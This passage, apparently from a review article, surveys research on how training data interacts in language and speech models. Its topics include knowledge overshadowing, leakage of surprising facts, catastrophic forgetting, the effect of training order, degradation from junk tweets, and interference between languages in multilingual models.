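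The same group measured the effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025). They trained models from scratch on artificial statements in pairs of groups. The statements in both groups shared most of their words, and a short distinctive part determined the right ending. One group was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The researchers then divided how often the model gave the common ending to a rare prompt by how often it gave that ending correctly. With *P* for the ratio between the groups, this relative error rate followed

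*R* = α · log(*P* / *P*_c)

where α and *P*_c are constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The rate rose in the same way with the length of the prompt relative to its distinctive part. In the question about North Korea, one word out of seven carries the distinction, which gives a ratio of 7.

The error rate also rose with model size, from 160 million to 13 billion weights. Under the capacity argument, it should have fallen, because larger models have more room for rare facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress more and merge rare patterns into common ones. These results are weak evidence about current models, because they come from small artificial datasets and models that are now several generations old.

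The rare facts were often still available. The researchers hid parts of the prompt to find words that had too little influence on the model's output, then adjusted the output to give those words more weight. Without retraining, this improved accuracy by 27.9% on their own test of overshadowing and by 13.1% and 18.3% on two others.

In a small domain such as chess, words like "fork" can call up the wrong association because they usually mean something else in other text. A few words of chess notation would normally make the chess meaning clear, so overshadowing should mostly affect short or ambiguous questions.

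### New facts that leak into other answers

Training on a single surprising text can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reported an early case. After a model learned a made-up claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, it also used 79 for mammals' running speed and the distance they travelled.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied this with 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords (colours, places, jobs or foods). They inserted one text at a time into a model's ordinary training, usually in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. According to one text, people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, the model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water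 by writing that the water was often a muddy brown but could also be vermilion.

To measure the leakage, they took prompts on the same theme as the keyword and averaged the ratio

P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

The best predictor of this score was how unexpected the keyword had been in the new text. There was very little leakage if the model had given the keyword a probability above about 0.001 before training, and usually some if the probability was lower. Three exposures were enough to produce this pattern, even with 20 batches between them.

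The leakage stayed mostly within the theme. Vermilion appeared in answers about the colour of sand and skin, but much less in answers about countries or jobs. A strange claim in a cookery book might therefore affect other answers about food, but it should rarely affect answers about chess. Putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it caused much less leakage, so most of the effect came from changes to the weights.

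Sun and colleagues found two remedies. They rewrote the texts that leaked most so that intermediate steps led up to the surprising word, which cut the median leakage score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama models. They also discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes, which cut the score by 96% in PaLM 2, while the model still learned the text. They don't know why this works. Leakage grew with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, so the cause may differ between models. All three are old, and a current model might leak less.

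### A speech model that guesses the wrong language

In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) measured a wrong association in models that handle speech as phonemes, the smallest sounds that distinguish one word from another. Two of the models, POWSM and PhoneticXeus, turn recordings into phonemes, and a third, based on CosyVoice3, turns phonemes into speech. All had trained on recordings in many languages, with one language per recording. The researchers gave them sentences that switch language halfway. In a sentence that mixed French and English, a model wrote the English "r" in "right" as a French "r".

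Their explanation is that the model guesses one language for the whole input and applies that language's sounds throughout. If so, the model should mainly lose sounds that language lacks, whereas poor recording quality or general confusion would affect all sounds alike. To test this, they compared sounds found in only one of the two languages with sounds found in both, first with each part of the sentence on its own and then with the parts together.

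When the parts were together, the models lost 32% to 79% of the unshared sounds they had got right before. This drop was 1.9 to 8.2 times the drop for shared sounds. On recordings of bilingual speakers, the models replaced 65% to 78% of the lost sounds with sounds from the other language. In a second set of recordings, the researchers joined clips of equal length and compared mixed-language pairs with single-language pairs, so neither length nor a change of speaker could explain the result.

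The recognisers behaved similarly with 43 languages outside their training data, treating each as one of their training languages. The higher their confidence in that match, the worse they recognised sounds that the matched language lacks, while recognition of shared sounds didn't suffer.

Yanuka and colleagues located the guess about the language inside the recognisers. They averaged the activations for each of 16 languages and found that the differences between these averages span 15 dimensions, less than 2% of each recogniser's width. When they changed only these dimensions to match another language during speech in a single language, the two recognisers lost 86–88% of the unshared sounds. The loss of shared sounds was only a quarter to a third as large. An equally large change in random dimensions had almost no effect, which shows that the guess about the language causes the errors.

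This suggested a repair. With *h* for the activations at one moment and proj for the part of them that lies in the language dimensions, the researchers replaced *h* with

*h* − proj(*h*) + proj(*h*_window)

Here *h*_window comes from running the same model on only about two seconds of speech around that moment. Everything else in the activations stays the same, and the model needs no label for the language being spoken. The table gives the results for the bilingual speakers' sentences. Interference is the drop in the model's accuracy on unshared sounds, measured in whichever part of the sentence has the larger drop.

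| Model | Interference before | After the repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech generator, fixed window | 0.302 | 0.199 | 34% |
| Speech generator, window matched to each language part | 0.302 | 0.093 | 69% |
| PhoneticXeus | 0.507 | 0.214 | 58% |
| POWSM | 0.448 | 0.288 | 36% |

The repair changed the recognisers' error rates on speech in one language by less than 0.35 percentage points. Running a recogniser on short windows also reduced interference, but raised its error rate by 1 to 3 points because the recogniser lost useful context along with the wrong guess.

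The models clearly had the skill, since they got far more of the sounds right when they were given each part of a sentence alone, and they recovered many of the sounds with no new training. The study shows that a second language in the input can suppress English sounds. It doesn't show whether learning French made the models worse at English overall, because it has no model trained on English alone. The sentences also switched language only once.

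### Why the effect of a text depends on the other texts

A model's associations with a cue depend on both where the cue appears and where it doesn't. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a set of examples had little effect alone but a strong effect when combined with harmless examples of the same kind.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on requests to name a bird, all from users with the same name. The answers were obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. The researchers then asked the model general questions under that user name, and 8.1% of its answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When they added 20,000 requests from users with other names to the training data, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% under the original user name but stayed low under others. None of the added examples taught the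 model to sound old-fashioned.

With only the old bird names, the model can't tell whether the old-fashioned style goes with bird questions or with the user, because the two always occur together. Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a small regression model, in which *u* is how strongly the learner links the style to the task and *v* is how strongly it links it to the user's name. With *n* old-fashioned examples and *m* ordinary ones, the learner in effect chooses *u* and *v* to minimise

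*n*(1 − *u* − *v*)² + (*a* + *q* · *m*)*u*² + *c* · *v*²

The first term is small when the two links together account for the old-fashioned answers. The constants *a* and *c* express a preference for small changes to the original model. Because a whole task is a much larger part of the input than a name, linking the style to the task takes a smaller change, so *a* is much smaller than *c*. The number *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the ordinary examples resemble the old-fashioned ones. Each ordinary example is evidence against a link to the task. The solution for the name is

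*v* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *m*))

General questions contain the name but not the task, so *v* also determines how much of the style appears in the answers. The researchers chose the values *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and *n* = 5,000 only for illustration. With these values and no ordinary examples, *v* is 0.03, because the learner links the style almost entirely to bird questions. Adding 20,000 closely matching ordinary examples raises *v* to 0.73, but with 20,000 unrelated examples, *q* is 0 and *v* stays at 0.03.

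The experiments broadly agree with this. In the bird experiment, general instructions used in place of the ordinary bird questions had no effect, and in another experiment unrelated examples weakened the effect without removing it. Contrast also explains why source tags help in pretraining, since a tag can separate kinds of text only if some documents lack it. But the regression model is simplified and doesn't explain why a large enough set of unusual examples can have an effect without any ordinary ones. Nearly all the language experiments used LoRA on two small models, none covered pretraining, and the automatic judge of the bird answers was lenient.

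This means that closely related text can change what a model learns from other examples far more than the same amount of unrelated text can. Testing a collection of text by itself may therefore miss interference with a skill that appears only when the training set also includes similar text that lacks one of the collection's features.

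## The order in which material is learned

Two models trained on the same examples can end up with different skills if the examples come in a different order. Text that a model trains on after learning a skill can overwrite that skill, and text it trains on beforehand can make the skill easier or harder to learn.

### Forgetting in small networks

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used small neural networks as models of human memory. They taught one network the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. After one round of the new training, the network could no longer answer the first set, and its outputs were often closer to a wrong number than to the right one. It even got worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belonged to both sets.

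McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment copied a study in which people learned an answer for each item on a list, and then a new answer for each of the same items. An extra signal indicated which list the network should answer from. After comparable training on the second list, people still remembered about half of the old answers, but the network remembered almost none. The network easily learned both lists when it trained on them together, so it had enough capacity for both. They also tried adding hidden units, changing the size of the training steps and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem.

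Roger Ratcliff found the same collapse in both large and small networks in 1990. The networks retained items learned in groups better than items learned singly, but the losses were still heavy. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

The later material in these experiments was closely related to the earlier material, using the same digits or list items but requiring different answers. The experiments show how much order can matter, but they don't show that training on recipes would interfere with a model's chess skill the way learning the twos interfered with the ones.

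### Why mixing in old examples helps

When training moves on to new material, nothing corrects changes to the weights that damage the old skill. The usual remedy is replay (or rehearsal), which means mixing some old examples into the new training. Anthony Robins showed in 1995 that rehearsal can also use substitutes that the network generates itself, which helps when the old examples are no longer available.

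A model with a single weight *w* shows why a small share of old examples can be enough. Suppose the old skill works best at *w* = 0 and the new text at *w* = 1, with losses of ½ · *a* · *w*² and ½ · *b* · (*w* − 1)². The constants *a* and *b* measure how much each depends on this weight. Training on the new text alone moves the weight all the way to 1. With a share δ of old examples, it stops at

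*w* = (1 − δ) · *b* / (δ · *a* + (1 − δ) · *b*)

Suppose a weight's best value is 0 for the old skill and 1 for the new text, and old examples make up 10% of the training mix. If the weight matters 100 times as much to the old skill as to the new text, it settles at about 0.08, and the old loss rises by less than 1% of the increase that would occur without replay. If the weight matters equally to both, it moves to 0.9, and the old loss rises by 81% of that increase.

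Replay works well when the two subjects depend on different weights, and poorly when they require strongly conflicting changes to the same weights. Real networks have so many weights that training can usually find values that suit both subjects, as it did when McCloskey and Cohen trained their network on both lists together.

### Social media posts as later training

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial online text harms a language model that has already been trained. They took four chat models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B), continued pretraining each one on Twitter/X posts, and then trained it on 5,000 examples of following instructions.

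The researchers defined junk in two ways. In the first, junk tweets were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while control tweets were longer than 100 tokens and had none. In the second, another language model sorted the tweets by content and labeled clickbait, exaggerated claims and superficial topics as junk. Its labels matched those of human judges 76% of the time. Every training set had about 1.2 million tokens, and the models went through it three times. For Llama 3, the three passes amounted to about one four-millionth of its pretraining.

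The table shows how Llama 3 scored, in per cent, on school science questions that it had to reason through step by step, and on RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts:

| Share of junk (%) | Science (short, popular junk) | Long texts (short, popular junk) | Science (junk by content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 |
| 20 | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 |
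| 50 | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| 80 | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| 100 | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 |

Without training on any tweets, the model scored 77.2% on science and 93.9% on long texts. Adding more short, popular tweets did more harm. When junk was defined by content, a mix with 20% better tweets was enough to prevent the loss, much as replay would.

Llama 3 was the most sensitive of the four models, scoring 14.9 points lower in science after training on short, popular tweets than after training on the control tweets. The gap was 6.7 points for the smallest Qwen model, 4.5 for the one with 7 billion weights and 3.9 for Qwen3. A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights lost 5 points on the harder science questions compared with the original, so size alone didn't prevent the loss.

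After training on short, popular tweets, Llama 3 got 501 of 1,172 science questions wrong, and 75% of its wrong answers came without any reasoning. After training on short tweets of any popularity, it got 402 wrong, 30% of them without reasoning. The tweets' shortness, which might be expected to lead to short answers, explains only part of the missing reasoning.

### Irrelevance or style?

None of these tweets had much to do with school science. If irrelevance were the cause of the harm, then long tweets, random tweets and ordinary web pages should have done about as much damage as the junk. Xing and colleagues ran these comparisons with Llama 3, using the same number of tokens and the same instruction examples afterwards:

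| Further pretraining on | Science (%) | Long texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long tweets with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 |

On long texts, training on web pages lowered the score by 3.6 points and training on junk tweets lowered it by 22.9, so the kind of text mattered far more than its irrelevance. The science results are less clear, because ordinary web pages lowered the score by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20-point drop from the junk. Any further training on raw text seems to have weakened this model's tendency to reason step by step, and the junk weakened it more.

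Short tweets and popular tweets harmed the model in different ways. On science, the gap between junk and control was 16.6 points when tweets were selected by popularity alone and 10 points when they were selected by length alone. On long texts, selecting by length produced a slightly larger gap than selecting by popularity (16.9 points against 13.7). The junk tweets had as varied a vocabulary as the control tweets and fewer duplicates, so repetition doesn't explain the harm. The junk tweets were also angrier and more negative, but Xing and colleagues don't claim that this caused the harm.

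The size of the training steps mattered at least as much as the text. With steps ten times the usual size, Llama 3 scored 11.6% on long texts after training on the junk and only 40.3% after training on the control tweets. With steps a tenth of the usual size, the scores were 87.6% and 91.9%.

### Incomplete recovery

Part of the damage was easy to repair. Right after training on the junk tweets, Llama 3 scored 30% on long texts, compared with 81% after the control tweets. Training on the 5,000 instruction examples raised these scores to 72% and 91%, so a large part of the immediate loss was a failure to follow instructions. On the harder science questions, though, the gap between junk and control grew slightly, from 5.2 to 7.1 points.

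Training on ten times as many instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, still left the model 17.3 points below the original on science questions answered step by step and 9 points below it on long texts. Further pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of web pages helped less, which isn't surprising, since the same kind of text had lowered the original model's science score. Both repairs used very little text compared with Llama 3's original training, so the results don't show that the damage is permanent.

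The researchers also asked the damaged model to criticise and revise its own answers, which raised its error rate. When a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the criticism, after six rounds the damaged model skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original. But GPT-4o-mini also corrected facts and logic in its criticism, so this doesn't prove that the damaged model's reasoning skill was intact.

The experiment is strong evidence that a small amount of text added late in training can harm unrelated skills. It doesn't show that the same tweets would cause this harm if they were mixed with trillions of other tokens from the start.

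### Milder forgetting in widely used models

Models that companies have specialised for one domain are a less artificial test. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared general Qwen 2.5 models with versions that were pretrained further on large collections of code or mathematics.

They counted forgetting question by question, because an average can hide it when a model loses some answers and gains others. Lucky guesses complicate the count. For questions with *k* options, if a model's accuracy is *a* before the new training and *a*′ after it, the measure is

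(share of questions right before and wrong after) − (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) · (1 − *a*′)

The subtracted term estimates how many questions the model guessed correctly the first time and missed the second. Suppose a model scores 70% both times on four-option questions, but 12% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. The subtracted term is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the questions, so the model has forgotten an estimated 12% − 3% = 9%.

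By this measure, the specialised models forgot a low to moderate amount across all subjects. The mathematics models forgot clearly more than the coding models, and larger models forgot slightly less than smaller ones. Specialisation rarely improved other subjects. Some of the loss was in the models' access to knowledge. For example, a coding model might answer a question about a US president and then continue with lines of code. Including worked examples in the prompt reduced this problem.

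Harmon and colleagues note that experiments on sequential training usually report much more forgetting than they found in widely used models. The specialised Qwen models read far more new text than Xing and colleagues' models did, apparently without comparable damage, although the tests differed. The amount of later text is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. Developers of commercial models may avoid forgetting by replaying general text or using small training steps, but comparing finished models can't separate such causes.

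### When the order of two subjects matters

Moving text from later to earlier in training can turn a loss of skill into a gain. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from each of four subjects: mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and training made the better ones more likely.

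They trained one model per subject, then trained others on two subjects in either order. The scores, in per cent correct, are for the subject in the first column:

| Tested on | Other subject | Tested subject only | Other subject afterwards | Other subject first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Maths | 38.3 | 25.4 | 40.8 |
| Science | Logic | 38.3 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| Science | Puzzles | 38.3 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
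| Maths | Science | 82.8 | 83.3 | 77.8 |
| Maths | Logic | 82.8 | 82.2 | 82.9 |
| Maths | Puzzles | 82.8 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Logic | Science | 88.1 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| Logic | Maths | 88.1 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Logic | Puzzles | 88.1 | 88.1 | 87.0 |

Training the model on science and then maths hurt its performance in both subjects, while the reverse order gave slightly better results in each than training on that subject alone. The model scored 5 points lower in maths when it had learned science first than when it had learned no science, so the subject learned last doesn't always have an advantage.

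The fall in science to 25.4% may be partly due to answer format. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing gets 25%. Before training, the model scored about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the required form. All the science training problems were multiple choice, and later training on maths may have weakened the model's tendency to answer such questions in the required form, along with any knowledge of science.

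Logic and science interfered with each other in a different way when the model learned them one after the other. Logic lost 5.1 points when science came afterwards and 7.6 when science came first. But when Yang and colleagues mixed the two subjects in one run, the model did better at both than it did with either order, so the conflict was not simply that the two subjects couldn't share one set of weights.

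Training on three subjects one after another made the effect larger. After science, then maths, then logic, the model got only 63.8% of the logic problems right. Since logic came last, the model can't have forgotten it, so the earlier training must have made it harder to learn. When the researchers mixed all three subjects, the model scored 95.4% on logic and 40% on science, both higher than with training on one subject alone, while maths fell by about 2 points to 80.4%. Some of the gain may come from extra practice, since the mixed run covered three sets of problems.

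Yang and colleagues don't know why the order matters so much, and they tested only one fairly small model. Their four subjects all call for careful reasoning, so the results are better evidence about related skills than about unrelated ones such as chess and recipes. The results do show that the same maths problems can help or harm science skills depending on when the model sees them, so it is too simple to say that maths harms science.

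### General text before a narrow skill

Most language models are trained on general text first and specialised text later. If the general text harms the skill, a model trained only on the specialised text should do better.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, made this comparison at OpenAI. They trained some models only on code in the programming language Python, and others first on English text and then on the same Python code. To express the benefit of the English text, they calculated how much extra Python a model without it would have needed to do equally well. When Python was scarce, this amount followed

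*D*_T = *k* · *D*_F^0.18 · *N*^0.38

Here *D*_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning set, *N* is the number of weights, and *k* is a constant of about 19,000. For a model with 40 million weights, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the English text helped about as much as 1,000 times that amount of Python would have.

Dividing the formula by *D*_F gives the benefit relative to the amount of Python available. This relative benefit shrinks as *D*_F^−0.82, so ten times as much Python makes it about 6.6 times smaller. When trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, with about a million weights, did better if they had never been trained on the English text.

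Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the first stage of training seemed to set the weights in a form that the second couldn't easily change. The small models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the amount of Python after which a model trained only on Python improves little.

The models being compared learned from the same target data, so the comparison is direct evidence of interference. But the researchers chose their training settings for models that learn English from scratch, and they didn't test whether better settings would remove the interference. They also thought larger models might behave differently, and the affected models were thousands of times smaller than those in common use today.

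### Too much pretraining

A similar effect appears in much larger models when pretraining is very long. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares copies of OLMo-1B that its developers had saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies trained on more text performed better. After fine-tuning on a set of conversations, a copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on school science. The 3-trillion-token copy did about as well as one trained on half as much text.

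The researchers looked for the cause in models with 15 million to 90 million weights, which they pretrained on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. They added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained for longer. Two effects therefore compete:

loss after the change = loss before the change + damage from the change

More pretraining lowers the first term and raises the second. At first, the first term falls faster than the second rises, but eventually the second rises faster, so the total falls and then rises. The turning point comes earlier when there is more noise.

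Fine-tuning with a fixed step size followed the same pattern. When the steps were large enough, longer pretraining eventually made the models worse even at the task they were fine-tuned on. Smaller steps reduce the damage but can keep a model from learning the new task well. These results fit the curvature argument about conflicting updates, since longer training seems to leave the weights where any change to them does more damage.

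Every copy was fine-tuned on the same examples, and only the amount of earlier general text changed, so the result supports the idea that general text can make a later skill harder to acquire. But the extra text was more of the same mixture, so the experiment doesn't show whether its content mattered or only the length of training. The effect didn't appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

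### Patterns without words

Unrelated material does not always interfere with what a model learns later. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on data containing no language before training them on language, and this improved the models.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. In this experiment, the grid had 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small network with random weights computed each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The researchers turned each block of four cells into a token for the language model to predict. Each sequence of grids followed a different rule, which the model had to work out from the earlier grids.

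The models first trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns and were then pretrained on ordinary text, code or mathematics. Comparison models skipped the patterns but got the same amount of ordinary text. Training on the patterns lowered perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) by 4–6% in the main comparisons, and models without it needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach a given level. In a model with 3 billion weights, the benefit lasted through 98 billion tokens of educational web pages. Starting with the patterns also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of natural language.

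The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. The share of school maths problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

Lee and colleagues then reset different parts of the network to random values after the first stage, to see which parts were responsible for the benefit. Resetting the attention layers did the most harm. These layers had learned to look back for earlier occurrences of a pattern, which is useful in any kind of sequence. For web text, however, the models did better when the researchers reset the layers that process each token separately, along with the layers that rescale the activations. What these layers had learned about the grids interfered with learning English. For code, resetting them made almost no difference.

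The same unrelated material helped one part of the network and hindered another, but the net effect was positive. Training on web text benefited most from complex, hard-to-predict patterns, and training on code from simpler ones. The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that unrelated data harms whatever a model learns next. It also suggests that interference can occur even when a model's overall score goes up.

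### Mixing the narrow subject in early

Developers who want a specialised model can avoid some of these problems by introducing the target domain during pretraining. DatologyAI tested this with 300 million tokens each of music, chemistry and proofs. It compared models that saw a domain only in fine-tuning with models that also saw it throughout pretraining, where it made up as much as 5% of the tokens.

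After fine-tuning, the models with early exposure had a lower loss on new text from the domain, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These differences are small, but for music, a model without early exposure needed 1.75 times as much pretraining to do as well. For proofs, a model with a billion weights and early exposure did better than one with 3 billion weights that was trained on proofs only during fine-tuning. Every model could repeat the domain text in fine-tuning for as long as that helped, so the models without early exposure weren't limited by too little fine-tuning.

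Early exposure also protected general knowledge. A model that already knew the domain needed smaller changes in fine-tuning, so it lost less of what it had learned from other text. With 10% replay of general text during fine-tuning, models without early exposure improved, but they still did worse on music than models with early exposure and no replay.

Mixing in domain text early can be a disadvantage when that text is very scarce. With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, long pretraining repeated the music so often that the models memorised it. For the 30-million-token set, introducing the music in the last tenth of pretraining worked better than mixing it in early.

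Early exposure to the target domain also helped more when the rest of the pretraining text had less in common with it. In a test on English-to-Japanese translation, early exposure to translated sentences lowered the loss by about 2% when a tenth of the other text was Japanese, and by about 5% when almost none was. General text that is very different from a narrow domain prepares a model poorly for it, but the model can learn the domain well if it trains on the two together instead of separately.

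### Does partly similar material do more harm?

Several studies suggest that later material damages an old skill most when the two are somewhat similar. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports experiments in which image networks learned one task and then a second. The researchers varied how similar the second task was to the first by mixing in different amounts of the first task's data. The networks forgot most when the two tasks were moderately similar.

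A very simple learner shows where such a peak can come from. It predicts a number as the dot product of its weights with an input, and it has one example to learn for each of two tasks, A and B. Both inputs have length 1, and the cosine between them is *c*. The learner first fits A exactly, then makes the smallest change to its weights that fits B exactly. With *y*_A and *y*_B for the right answers, its error on A is now

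*c* · (*y*_B − *c* · *y*_A)

The bracket is the correction that the learner had to make for B, and *c* is the share of it that spills over to A. If the inputs have nothing in common, nothing spills over. If they are identical and have the same answer, there is nothing to correct. When a single hidden rule produces both answers, the average squared error, as a share of the average squared answer, is

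*c*² · (1 − *c*²)

This is 0.01 when *c* is 0.1, reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *c* is about 0.71, and drops to 0.09 when *c* is 0.95.

The peak depends on similar inputs having similar answers. If the answers to A and B are unrelated, the average error is instead *c*² · (1 + *c*²), which keeps rising as the inputs become more similar. McCloskey and Cohen's lists were an extreme case, because the same items needed new answers.

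More detailed theories only partly agree. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) distinguishes between similarity in the input features two tasks depend on and similarity in how they turn those features into answers. If one kind stays fixed, forgetting usually peaks at an intermediate level of the other. In the model of *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a peak appears only in networks with far more weights than they need, while very high similarity reduces forgetting in networks of any size. The effect can also vary in experiments. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work from 2013 in which the influence of similarity depended on the type of unit in the network.

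There is little evidence on this for language models. In *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of GPT-2 models, OLMo-1B and the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, each on a single domain from Wikipedia or from scientific papers. They then tested each copy on new text from the same domain. Training on scientific papers always helped, but training on Wikipedia domains, which were more like the models' original training data, tended to make the models worse at the domain they had just been trained on.

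Öncel and colleagues found that most of the damage in OLMo-1B came from a few tokens that have nothing to do with any subject, such as line breaks. The model got worse at predicting these tokens whatever domain it trained on. It presumably learned enough from a new domain to outweigh this loss, but had little left to learn from a familiar one. This suggests that the similarity of the text was not the main cause of the harm. The study also measured only how training on a domain affected performance in that same domain, not its effect on other skills.

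Other results loosely fit the idea that later training interferes more when it resembles the earlier material. Training on Amazon reviews made Krishna and colleagues' model worse on Flipkart reviews but not on maths, though training on film reviews improved its results on Flipkart. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the largest loss was between maths and science, which have a lot in common, but logic and puzzles hardly affected each other despite being similar. If the idea is right, later training on other board games should harm a chess model more than training on recipes.

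Training on very different material is safe for an earlier skill only if the network represents the two separately. In the image experiments, a dissimilar second task did less damage when the network's internal representations kept the two tasks apart. This separation developed on its own when the first stage of training included both animals and objects. A large model trained on text about both chess and cookery since the start of pretraining probably separates them already. A small network trained only on chess may not, and the first recipes it trains on could do more harm to its chess skill.

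## Languages trained together: the largest measured case

Interference between languages is easier to measure than interference between subjects. Researchers can add Finnish to a model's training text or leave it out, but subjects are harder to separate because a single newspaper mixes politics, sport and cookery. Linguists have sorted languages into families, which gives a rough scale of relatedness. Tests such as FLORES contain the same sentences in a hundred or more languages, so researchers can compare results across languages.

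In 2020, Alexis Conneau and colleagues described the "curse of multilinguality". When they trained models of a fixed size on more languages, results at first improved, especially in languages with little text, but got worse beyond a certain number of languages. The usual explanation is that the languages must share the model's limited capacity. But adding languages often also leaves less training for each one, which alone would lower the results.

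### What drove interference in translation

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, looked for the causes in models that mostly translated from English. They considered five: the model's size, the amount of data for the language being tested, that language's share of the training examples, the number of other languages, and their similarity to it. They compared a model trained on one language pair with a model trained on several, using the relative difference in loss:

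(*L*_alone − *L*_mixed) / *L*_alone

This is negative when the other languages do harm.

To test whether similarity between languages matters, the researchers trained models on 15.2 million English–Spanish sentence pairs and the same number of pairs linking English to French, Czech, Russian or Chinese. The choice of added language made little difference. French tended to help more than Chinese only when they cut the Spanish data to 118,000 pairs, roughly as much text as 30 novels. To test whether the number of languages matters, they divided the same 15.2 million extra pairs among 1, 4 or 14 languages. Using more languages did no extra harm, and it helped slightly when Spanish data were scarce.

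The other three factors mattered much more. When Spanish made up 20% of 75 million pairs, models with 11 million and 44 million weights had severe interference. A model with 176 million weights had none, and one with 704 million did better than it would have on Spanish alone. With only 3.8 million Spanish pairs and 32 times as much data for other languages, the largest model's loss was more than 10% lower than without the other languages. All the models trained for at most 100,000 steps, so the mixed ones trained on less Spanish. That may explain some of the harm to the small models, but the largest model still benefited from the other languages.

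Developers can change a language's share of training without collecting more text. If *D* is the amount of text in a language, they make its share proportional to

*D*^(1/*T*)

where *T* is called the temperature. Suppose one of two languages has 100 times as much text as the other. The smaller one gets 1% of the training at a temperature of 1, 9% at 2 and 28% at 5. Many earlier studies used 5. Shaham and colleagues found that 1 or 2 was often better for their larger models, and they suspect that a badly chosen temperature caused some of the severe interference in earlier reports.

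### Which languages help or harm each other

Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained very small, two-layer models on each of 83 languages and on every pair. Adding a second language raised the loss on the first in every case but one, where adding Croatian slightly improved Bosnian. But every model trained for 10,000 steps, so those trained on two languages presumably got about half as much training in each. The matrix can't show how much of the harm came from interference rather than from this reduced training.

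Adding a second language leaves less training for the first, which could lower skill by itself. Comparing different second languages avoids this problem, because each takes up the same share of the training. Languages with the same script interfered less with each other, while belonging to the same family made no clear difference. In a later test with 24-layer models, a model trained only on Greek identified the purpose of 45.8% of users' requests. The average was 42.7% with Kurdish or Malagasy as the second language, and 40.2% with Tamil or Malayalam. Less training on Greek can't explain the 2.5-point gap between these averages.

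The largest study so far uses a score that allows for the lost training. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights and text in more than 400 languages. To measure how a second language affects a target language, they trained a model with 2 billion weights on the target language alone for *d* = 42 billion tokens and noted its loss. They then trained a model of the same size on equal parts of both languages and counted the tokens, *n*, that it needed to reach the same loss. The score is

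−(*n* − 2*d*) / *d* = 2 − *n*/*d*

If the second language has no effect, the score is 0 and the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language. A score of −0.4 means that it needs 2.4 times the monolingual model's 42 billion tokens, or 100.8 billion. Half of these, 50.4 billion, are in the target language, so the second language has increased the amount of target text needed by 20%. In general, the bilingual model needs 1 − score/2 times as much target text as the monolingual model, so a score of +0.4 means that it needs 20% less.

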